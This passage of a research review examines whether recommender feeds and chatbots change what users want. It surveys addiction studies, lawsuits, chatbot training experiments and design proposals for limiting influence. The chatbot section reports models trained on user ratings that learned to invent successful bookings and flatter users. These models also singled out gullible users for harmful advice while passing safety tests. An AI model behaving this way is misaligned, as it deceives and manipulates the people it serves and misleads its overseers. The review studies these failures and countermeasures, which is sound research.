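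This is weak evidence of addiction. Becker and Murphy use their stock to explain why people find it hard to quit, whereas the stock here describes a rise in interest that ends within seven minutes. Viewing time also appears on both sides of the equation, because it determines both *C* and the fraction of the clip watched. And the stock barely accumulates, because the settings Xu and colleagues chose make each clip's weight differ from the next one's by a factor of ten. If a viewer watches each clip for the same length of time, a single clip makes up about 90% of the stock.

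A positive *w* could even come from the feed learning what the viewer likes. A feed that adapts within a session has more data about the viewer after ten clips than after two, so its later clips may suit her better. She would then finish more of them, even if her wants had not changed.

Xu and colleagues also trained a language model to imitate viewers and used it to test feeds with more varied clips. In the simulation, variety moved the peak from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3 and made *w* negative. The simulated viewers had been rewarded for behaving as the equation predicts, so the result depends on whether the equation describes people accurately. Xu and colleagues add that companies could use the simulator to keep adults coming back, by scheduling clips so that viewers never reach the point of fatigue. This would be a commercial version of the laboratory method used by Dezfouli and colleagues,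 who trained an optimizer on a model of the person.

### Wellbeing, addiction and dopamine

The average benefit of cutting back on social media looks small. We would expect a clearer benefit if feeds commonly caused something like drug addiction. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomized trials with 1,491 participants. Reducing or stopping social media use lowered depressive symptoms by a quarter of a standard deviation, so the average person who cut back had milder symptoms than about 60% of those who didn't. Results varied considerably between trials, and participants knew whether they had cut back, so their expectations may have contributed.

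Research on wellbeing more broadly has had mixed results, according to *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), a review of trials in which people took a break from social media. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who received the bonus reported better concentration, but their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. Turner and colleagues found no link between a person's wellbeing and how that person learned from likes.

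A small average effect doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people. Nor does it rule out preference shifts, since a person can come to want an app more without becoming unhappy. But it is a reason to be careful with the word "addiction". The World Health Organization recognizes gaming disorder as a medical condition, but none of these studies diagnosed anyone with a disorder. Lindström and colleagues state that their data do not directly show whether intense use is addictive. Allcott and colleagues define addiction so broadly that it would include anyone who regularly eats more chocolate than planned and craves it more as a result.

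The popular claim that apps deliver "hits" of dopamine has even less support. Lindström and colleagues cite brain scans in which likes engaged much the same systems as other rewards, which suggests that a like is an ordinary reward rather than a drug-like one. *Beyond physical isolation*, a review of how digital life affects social contact, says there is limited direct evidence that everyday digital content triggers specific bursts of dopamine. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* likewise calls the neural link between online outrage and reward hypothetical.

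### Legal findings and the missing half of the evidence

Courts and regulators have nevertheless begun to act on addictive design. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman who says she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge let the $6 million verdict stand, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies have appealed, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

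The European Commission has issued two preliminary findings against TikTok. In February it objected to features such as infinite scroll, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called that finding "categorically false". In November the Commission said the recommender itself draws users into "rabbit holes" of content about sadness, self-harm and body image (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

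The November finding concerns a feed that shows people more of whatever they interact with, which is also how the feed that showed only cooking clips worked. Such a feed can do harm without having learned anything about how people learn.

The studies of posting and screen time have a similar gap, because they measure the person and not the ranking system. Suppose a woman watches a little more each month. The feed may have become better at finding the kinds of clips she already liked. It may have followed her tastes and strengthened them by accident. Or its training may have favored sequences of clips that change what she wants, because that change leads her to watch more. Her viewing record could look the same in all three cases.

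Testing whether a feed exploits users' learning requires access to its ranking system. A company could train one version to count only the immediate response to each clip and another to count responses over several weeks, then assign users to them at random. If the second version exploits learning, it should sometimes choose a clip that raises later viewing over the one likely to get the best immediate response. That pattern alone would not prove manipulation, since a music feed might do the same to introduce a listener to jazz. Researchers would also have to offer users a choice outside the app some weeks later and ask whether they are glad to have their new preferences.

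## Evidence from chatbots

Researchers can look inside many chatbots, because several companies publish language models for anyone to download, but they rarely get to see the ranking system behind a video feed. They can train one of these models on a response signal and see what it learns. They can also hold its behavior at a chosen level and see how people change over a month of talking to it.

### Training for a thumbs-up

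Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful advice. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to make well-rated replies more probable and badly rated ones less probable, then used the updated chatbot in the next round. They stopped when the ratings no longer rose.

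They chose four settings in which they expected a responsible reply to earn worse ratings than a harmful one.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something the user already wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user and leave out the risks |
| Travel booking | No mention of the error that had blocked the booking | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
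| Advice on a harmful choice | A good experience after the user tried it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinion | Agree strongly with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the training method could find it only through random variation in the chatbot's replies. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one about three times as large.

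In the therapy and politics settings, the user's wish or opinion existed before the conversation, and the chatbot learned to satisfy it. In travel booking, the chatbot exploited users' inability to see the error. Only the advice setting has something like an influence incentive, because there the chatbot changed what users did and earned better ratings later in the conversation as a result. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, since their simulated users had a good experience whenever they made the harmful choice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training teaches a chatbot whatever behavior the ratings reward, but much weaker evidence that it teaches a chatbot to change what people want.

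### Harm aimed at a few users

Many real people would not thank a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most rated the chatbot sensibly, but a minority gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It identified the minority by their background descriptions, which contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The targeting also appeared when the descriptions differed in other ways.

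An example with invented numbers shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose ordinary users give a thumbs-up to 80% of responsible replies and 10% of harmful ones, while susceptible users give it to 30% of responsible replies and 90% of harmful ones. If 2% of users are susceptible, a chatbot gets a thumbs-up on 79.0% of replies when it is responsible with everyone, 11.6% when it is harmful with everyone, and 80.2% when it is harmful only with susceptible users. A developer who watched only the average would see the change from responsible behavior to selective harm as a slight improvement. Selective harm gets the best ratings however small the susceptible group is, provided the chatbot can recognize its members.

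Standard safety tests missed the problem too. On public tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained chatbots often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not change.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, one of which was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, the therapy chatbot was nearly as harmful as it was without them. But its safety test scores improved, which could give a developer false confidence.

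In the other, a separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, screened conversations and removed the harmful ones before training. The four versions tested included one with a written list of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Screening often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In travel booking, screening stopped the chatbot from inventing successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, which is harder to recognize as manipulation. In therapy and politics, the chatbot learned harmful behavior from borderline conversations that the screening model had let through.

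Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not have helped much either. When the researchers had a trained therapy chatbot write out its thoughts before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They call this "motivated reasoning" but caution that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at its reply.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues reply that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would rate replies as the simulated ones did, which seems plausible. They also optimized the chatbots' replies only one or two messages ahead. When they tried up to ten, training became too unstable to increase the harm further. The chatbots therefore could not learn slower forms of influence that take weeks to work.

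### How preference training amplifies agreement

Companies have relied more on paid raters than on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The raters compare pairs of replies, a *reward model* learns to predict which reply they would prefer, and the company trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Researchers suspect that this procedure makes chatbots *sycophantic*, meaning that they endorse a user's beliefs even when those beliefs are false.

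Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when that happens. In the ideal case, training turns the original model *π*_base into a new one:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here *x* is the user's message, *y* is a possible reply, *r* is the score from the reward model, and *β* sets how hard training pushes toward high scores. Suppose a user states a false belief and the original model agrees 20% of the time. If an agreeing reply scores 1 and a correction scores 0, the trained model agrees 40% of the time when *β* is 1 and 65% when *β* is 2. A model that originally agreed only 0.1% of the time would still agree less than 1% of the time with either value of *β*, so a very low initial rate of agreement gives some protection.

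More generally, agreement increases whenever agreeing replies have a higher average value of *e*^(*βr*) than corrections do. Under gentle training, this happens when agreeing replies have the higher average score. Under stronger training, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average.

The scores reflect the raters' preferences. In the standard model of comparisons, a gap of 1 means that raters pick the agreeing reply over the correction 73% of the time. But even if raters prefer agreement most of the time, that doesn't guarantee that training will increase it. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing replies with a correction. They pick each of the first nine over the correction 60% of the time, but pick the tenth, which is very bad, only 1% of the time. They prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, yet the agreeing replies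 have a slightly lower average score than the correction, so gentle training would reduce agreement.

Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they used publicly available reward models to score 64 replies that gave in and 64 that held to the facts. On 30 to 40% of the questions, the replies that gave in scored higher on average. The researchers then had a chatbot generate several replies and keep the one with the highest score. As the theory predicts, choosing from more replies made the chatbot more sycophantic on the questions where giving in had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

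The paper also derives the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement. The correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. In the example, the penalty is 1 and agreement stays at 20%. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult because a reply can endorse a belief by what it leaves out. The paper does not test the correction in training.

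Some deference is present before any of this training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, October 2026) compared 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. It separated how sure a model was of its answer from how much a user's claim influenced that answer, because a model that rarely changes its answer may have been surer to start with. Claims in the question influenced all the models' answers even before the models had been trained to act as assistants, and had more influence when attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source.

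The tendency to drop an answer when a user objects had a different origin. The original models mostly kept their answers when told "I don't think that's right", while every model with later assistant training changed its answers more often. If the user also named an alternative, most of these models dropped high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, since a model that treated the objection as evidence should keep its high-confidence answers more often. The models had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models behind leading chatbots.

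### When the ratings come from users

Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because that person is more likely to share any mistaken belief in the message. They have not tested this, but users who give a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up are usually rating a response to their own message.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update trained partly with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's early assessment was that this reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

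OpenAI's pre-release tests did not measure sycophancy, and its standard evaluations looked good. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In the same statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

This is a real case of the failure that Williams and colleagues simulated, but it is less informative than an experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings.

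In Meta's experiment with heart emojis, Han and colleagues isolated the effect by training three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted hearts, then randomly assigning real users to them. Each version answered at least a million messages.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
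| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The versions trained for hearts were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. However, the version that gave hearts the most weight scored 16% lower on the company's measure of helpfulness. The reward model also tended to penalize justified refusals, because users seldom give hearts to refusals.

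What the chatbot learns depends on which reaction the company rewards. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation. Rewarding time spent chatting would presumably not train a chatbot to say goodbye so often. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit in which five of six companion apps used guilt or similar tactics when a user tried to leave, and those tactics increased engagement.

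### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative experiment on the human side, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. To vary a chatbot's friendliness precisely, they used a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activity to push its replies in a chosen direction.

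In this case, the direction was *relationship-seeking*, which covers humor, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience, and signs of interest in a lasting bond. A multiplier, *λ*, set its strength. At +1 the chatbot was as warm and personal as the trial allowed, at −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. A test with 297 people confirmed that each increase in *λ* made the chatbot seem warmer without making it less coherent. It was also harder for users to talk the chatbot out of its assigned manner than when researchers used written instructions to set it.

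The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five doses, from −1 to +1. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

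After the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Kirk and colleagues describe this as habituation, but slightly more than half of the change came from rising ratings of the cold chatbots. Those ratings rose by 0.19 points per session, while ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17, or about 3 points over the month.

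Ordinary learning might explain both trends. If people rate a conversation partly by comparing it with what they expected, a warm chatbot will seem less special once they expect warmth, and a cold one will disappoint them less once they expect coldness. Ratings of helpfulness fit this account, since people rated warm and cold chatbots about equally helpful at the start and continued to do so.

Signs of attachment, by contrast, increased. Every week, participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations were over. Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it as their main measure of wanting. It was 6 points higher with warm chatbots than with cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week across all groups, and somewhat faster with warmer chatbots. Meanwhile, participants felt less understood by the chatbot over time.

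People who had used warm chatbots also said they were more likely to seek companionship from AI in the future, by 6 points. In the single-session trial, the dose made no significant difference to this answer a month later, so the effect may require repeated conversations.

The month of conversations had no detectable benefit to health. Warm chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones did, but the warm chatbots' benefit shrank over time. After four weeks, the two groups did not differ in emotional health (depression, anxiety and wellbeing combined) or social health (loneliness and social contact). People assigned to personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

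### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk and colleagues estimated trends in wanting and liking for each participant, because averages across participants can hide cases where the two diverge. They measured liking as the average of likeability and engagement ratings, and wanting as separation distress.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

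The 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less fit the pattern associated with addiction in the theory of wanting and liking. But that figure covers all the groups, including people with cold chatbots, and wanting and liking moved together for most people. The figure is also below the roughly 28% expected if the two trends were unrelated, since wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%.

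The comparison between groups is better evidence because people were randomly assigned to them. For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more developed this profile, a difference of about 4 percentage points. There was one extra case for every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot rather than politics with a cold one. The *p*-value for the smaller effect was 0.025 in a test only for an increase. It would be about 0.05 in a test for a change in either direction, so the evidence for that effect is fairly weak.

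The measure of wanting is also a problem. Sadness that a week's conversations are over is a conscious emotion rather than an urge triggered by a cue, and someone could feel it simply because they are fond of the chatbot. Most of the rise in sadness also came in the fourth week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. A trend fitted to four weekly answers will slope upward even if only the last answer is high.

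In the study's one test of behavior, participants could spend unpaid time at the end saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. The odds were twice as high after a month of use as after a single session, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. Within the month-long trial, people with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones. Participants otherwise talked to the chatbot on a fixed schedule for pay, so how much they used it is weak evidence of how much they wanted to. A better test would leave the chatbot available after the payments stopped and count how many participants came back.

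The effects also don't increase with dose as those of drugs usually do. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate *λ* of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that very warm chatbots put people off, much as robots that look almost human do. This is little reassurance about current products, though. The researchers tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point per year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a *λ* of 0.28, so further increases would bring it closer to the peak.

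Raising *λ* may have changed more than the chatbot's warmth. In the researchers' tests, raising it from −1.5 to 1.5 increased the model's sycophancy score from 37% to 89%, so people may have become attached partly because the chatbot agreed with them.

### Other trials and reports

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of similar length by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

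On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or something else could have caused both changes. People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for their levels at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more.

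For a given amount of use, people whose chatbot spoke in either voice were less dependent on it than people who typed, and those with the expressive voice were the least dependent. These differences faded with heavy use. Personal topics were associated with more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that personal topics made people rely on the chatbot more.

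Part of the disagreement may come from how Fang and colleagues adjusted for time. People used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4, so the assigned design affected how long they talked. Comparing people with equal use therefore means comparing an average user of the expressive voice with an unusually keen user of text. If keen users are more dependent to begin with, the voice will look safer than it is. An optimizer that rewarded time spent would favor the expressive voice whether or not it was safer.

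These trials recruited from the general public, and few participants became strongly dependent. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead examined people who already considered themselves addicted, using 334 Reddit entries, of which 197 mentioned symptoms. In 55% of those 197, the chatbot dominated the person's thoughts or behavior. About a third described conflict with school, work or other parts of life, and 23% described trying and failing to cut down. One person kept deleting the app and downloading it again. In 19%, the person felt bad when they couldn't use the chatbot.

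Shen and colleagues sorted most of the cases into three types. The largest group (125) had become absorbed in role-play, often with fictional characters or celebrities, and some had struggled with excessive daydreaming before they used a chatbot. Another 86 had formed a friendship or romance with a chatbot, and 13 kept asking it questions to satisfy their curiosity. In all three types, according to the study, the chatbot let people get exactly what they asked for with almost no effort.

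Several of these accounts fit the theories of addiction well. One person knew that the relationship wasn't real and sometimes cried about the time it took, but felt too used to it to stop. Shen and colleagues found five of the six standard components of behavioral addiction. Their list of symptoms does not include the sixth, tolerance, which is the need for more and more of the activity. The study cannot show how common such cases are, because the researchers searched for posts about addiction. No one examined the writers or checked what they reported. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) likewise reports interviews with people who turned to AI companions more and more for reassurance, and with one who felt sad about having no one else to talk to.

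Other studies find benefits. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when people felt heard. It also cites structured programs that reduced anxiety. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to users who grow attached to them, cites a study in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), one survey linked chatbot attachment to both higher wellbeing and a less clear sense of self.

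A lonely person may feel better after each conversation with a chatbot but, over a year, make less effort to see other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, for about a year and reports that sustained companionship predicted less human contact and, through that, lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and they had chosen to use the app themselves, so other differences between people could explain the link. About a quarter of those who answered had stopped using chatbots altogether, which suggests that many people can quit.

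Chatbots may not be unusually addictive either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

### Two halves of one loop

Williams and colleagues trained their chatbots on ratings, but the users were simulated and had no lasting preferences that could change. Kirk and colleagues measured changes in real people, but their chatbots did not learn from those people. Han and colleagues came closer to testing the full feedback loop, because they used real users both to train their chatbot and to test it. But they counted heart reactions and did not test whether people had come to want the chatbot more.

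In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the dose of warmth that people found most engaging was also the one that made them most attached. A company that trained only for good ratings could therefore end up choosing the dose that creates the most attachment, even if attachment added nothing to the ratings. Collecting the ratings later would not necessarily prevent this, since people still preferred the warm chatbots by 4 points after twenty sessions.

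That argument assumes that training for ratings makes a chatbot warmer in the sense that Kirk and colleagues studied. The heart-trained chatbots only partly fit that assumption. They became more cheerful and did best in conversations about companionship, but they also asked fewer questions and ended conversations sooner, which might weaken attachment.

A company could test the link by repeating Meta's experiment for a month or more, with the same random assignment. It would need to ask users each week how much they enjoyed the chatbot and record how often they returned without a reminder. If the version trained for hearts made users return more often while their enjoyment stayed flat or fell, its training would have made them want the chatbot more without liking it more.

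## Which values should count, and designs that limit influence

Even a perfect trial could show only that a chatbot changed what its users want, and someone would still have to decide whether the change was bad. Teachers and therapists also change what people want, and people pay them to do it. A student who found poetry dull may love it after a good course. Kanwal and Tran note that public health workers try to change preferences shaped by addiction or misinformation, such as a taste for smoking. A designer who wants to limit a system's influence therefore needs a way to tell harmful changes from welcome ones.

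### Willing and unwilling addicts

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* offers one way to separate the values a person endorses from their other desires. He imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants the desire to stay off it to win. The willing addict is content with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. The two may take the drug equally often, in which case a log of their behavior would look the same. They differ in what they want to want, which is their endorsed value.

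By this test, a change harms people if it leaves them with desires they reject on reflection. An app that pulls the nurse away from the sleep she wants has harmed her, while a music feed has not harmed a listener who is glad to have learned to love jazz. Learned value and wanting cannot distinguish these cases, since both may be high in the nurse and in the listener.

The test fails if the system has also shaped the endorsement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Because its training rewards it for her future satisfaction, the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and approving of what the assistant did, though she would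 have been horrified by this outcome when she made the original request.

Frankfurt's essay contains a partial answer. He argued that even the willing addict lacks free will, because his craving would win whether or not he approved of it. So we can ask whether Alice is happy now and also whether she could go back to healthy food if she changed her mind. Someone who loves an app is better off if they can give it up for a month. But even if Alice could go back, the assistant would still have talked her out of a wish she had good reason to keep.

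### Eight choices of judge

A DR-MDP is a decision model in which a person's reward function can change, so the designer has to choose whose evaluation counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight choices. The table applies them to Bob, who scores each conspiracy theory at −100 before the AI converts him and at 100 afterward. Being left alone scores zero.

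| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Score for three showings |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | 100 |
| Final reward | The person at the end | 300 |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | −300 |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each moment without the AI | −300 |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Ruled out |
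| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | −100 for the first, so the AI never starts |
| Privileged reward | Whichever version of the person the designer trusts | −300 or 300 |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the AI could bring about | Ruled out |

Final reward favors converting Bob even over a single step, because it counts only the converted Bob's values. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, since raters judge a reply after reading it. A reply that wins them over by flattery or by hiding information scores well.

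Initial reward protects Bob only if he has not yet been converted when the system first learns his preferences. If he already believes the theories, the system keeps him believing them, and if he recovers by chance, it converts him again. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences could keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that he would otherwise have come to question. Learning the patient's preferences again every few months might not help, because by then he may ask for more of that encouragement.

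Maximizing initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it was meant to respect. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that maximizes his initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one, although as a poet he scores every step at −10. Maximizing natural shifts reward has the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the AI had left him alone. It also means not helping people develop in ways they would not have managed alone.

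Constrained real-time reward prevents influence by definition, but in most of the paper's examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing. Myopic reward can favor clickbait. Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right judge, but picking the judge is the original problem.

The paper proposes ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". It accepts a policy only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as doing nothing. Among the accepted policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. This allows influence that every version welcomes, but a single dissenting version can block it. That seems right for Bob. However, the case of the tired woman whose AI trainer nudges her to exercise has the same mathematical structure, so ParetoUD blocks the trainer too. Any rule based only on the scores must either permit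 both the trainer and the conversion or forbid both.

Addiction makes the veto worse. If a person could become heavily addicted and would then reject treatment, ParetoUD rules treatment out.

The addiction models also raise the question of what to measure, which the eight objectives don't answer because they specify only when to ask the person. If the scores come from clicks, sensitization looks like a new preference, because a higher *κ* produces more clicks. Ratings of each session may not show this change at all.

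### Preferences about preferences

Reward functions in a DR-MDP can score actions but not the change from one reward function to another. Bob can object to seeing conspiracy theories, but he cannot directly object to becoming someone who likes them. Franklin and colleagues argue that any ethics of preference change must include such objections. They distinguish meta-preferences, which are about the preferences a person has or will have, from "preference-change preferences", which are about how those preferences form.

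Meta-preferences don't always take priority, since a strong desire may outweigh a weak wish to be rid of it. How a preference is changed also matters, even if the person accepts the result. Franklin and colleagues draw on the view that unconscious influence is wrong because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. On that view, inducing an addiction is unacceptable, while learning and deliberately working on one's own character are fine.

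This rule works better in Alice's case than asking whether she is satisfied, because she does not know why her worries faded. It also fits sensitization, which can happen without people noticing. The cocaine users who kept pressing a button they called worthless could not have explained their choice. But the rule may exclude too much, because ordinary reward learning is often unconscious too. For example, few people could explain how they came to like coffee.

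Kanwal and Tran turn meta-preferences into limits on how a person's preferences develop over time. The system maximizes its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- *Inner coherence:* the system must not set short-term wants too strongly against the person's goals, identity and values.
- *Reflective endorsement:* the person must not look back on the whole course of events with much regret.
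- *Bounded influence:* preferences may move only so far from where they would have gone under a chosen baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity:* the system must not make the factual beliefs behind a preference less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty:* if the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

Inner coherence would count against an app that makes the nurse want what she doesn't endorse. A system could also restore coherence by talking her out of caring about sleep. Reflective endorsement would not prevent this, because it relies on the person's judgment at the end of the period. Bounded influence might:

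$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B$$

Here *Δ_θ(t)* is the gap at time *t* between the person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline, and *B* is the designer's budget for the sum of these gaps over time. A lasting change keeps using up the budget for as long as it lasts, so, oddly, a month's obsession with gambling videos may use less of it than a lifelong love of jazz.

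Kanwal and Tran also concede that a baseline of no intervention is not enough for someone already addicted, because leaving that person alone preserves the addiction. They present the constraints as a sketch and leave open how to measure preferences, choose the baseline and set the limits.

### Looking less far ahead

Engineers can limit influence without settling which values should count if they design the system so that influencing people doesn't raise its score. The simplest way is to shorten the horizon over which the optimizer adds up responses. A system trained on ten-step sequences cannot learn a form of influence that takes twenty steps to carry out. Other forms remain possible but no longer raise the score, as in Bob's case when the horizon is one or two steps.

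The earlier example of the woman with the video app shows how crude this method is. Better sessions began to produce a net gain on the fifteenth evening and sensitizing notifications on the nineteenth, so only a horizon of 15 to 18 evenings would favor the better sessions without the notifications. That window depends on the invented numbers, and a real company would not know where its own window lay or whether it had one. A short horizon also permits anything that brings an immediate gain. If unpredictable notifications got more clicks from the first day, even a system with a one-step horizon would send them and sensitize people as a side effect.

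### Scoring people as they were

Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding the feed for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. If political posts make a user angry and she clicks more as a result, the extra clicks don't increase the reward. The prediction must leave out the effect of earlier posts, which engineers could achieve by training the model on people who had each seen only one post.

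Carey and colleagues argue for this design from a causal diagram and did not test it on a feed. They warn that it could fail if the system still has an incentive to control something closely related to opinions, such as mood, because controlling that could also change opinions. The design also has the same weakness as initial reward. A new user may have a learned value of 0.1 for chess only because she has never watched any, and a feed scored on that opinion would keep undervaluing chess after she had learned to love it. If a user arrives already sensitized, "original opinions" estimated from her clicks would include the high *κ*.

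Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, develop a more general method. The designer first marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs are an example. The system then scores each action *a* by

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}$$

This is the total reward from taking *a* and following policy *π* afterward, calculated as if the delicate state **Z** developed as it would under a default action *ā*. The system can respond to changes in the delicate state, but it gains nothing by causing them.

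Their first test is a small game in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 and the long path is worth 1, but a person blocks the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained with the new objective takes the long path, because the person's position is delicate. If the person ends up in the river by accident, though, this agent takes the short path.

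Farquhar and colleagues then returned to the simulated news feed of Krueger and colleagues, in which selection among many learners had made users' interests drift faster. They changed the scores used for selection so that a learner got no credit for clicks that came from changed interests. Users' interests then drifted more slowly, accuracy fell only slightly, and training took less than 15% longer. But interests drifted even when the feed chose articles at random, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

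The method therefore guarantees safety only if the delicate state is "stable", Farquhar and colleagues' term for a state that is rarely harmed by actions not aimed at it. A person who learns from reward may not be stable in this sense. The feed that showed only cooking clips was not designed to change anyone, but its viewer still ended up choosing cooking 98% of the time.

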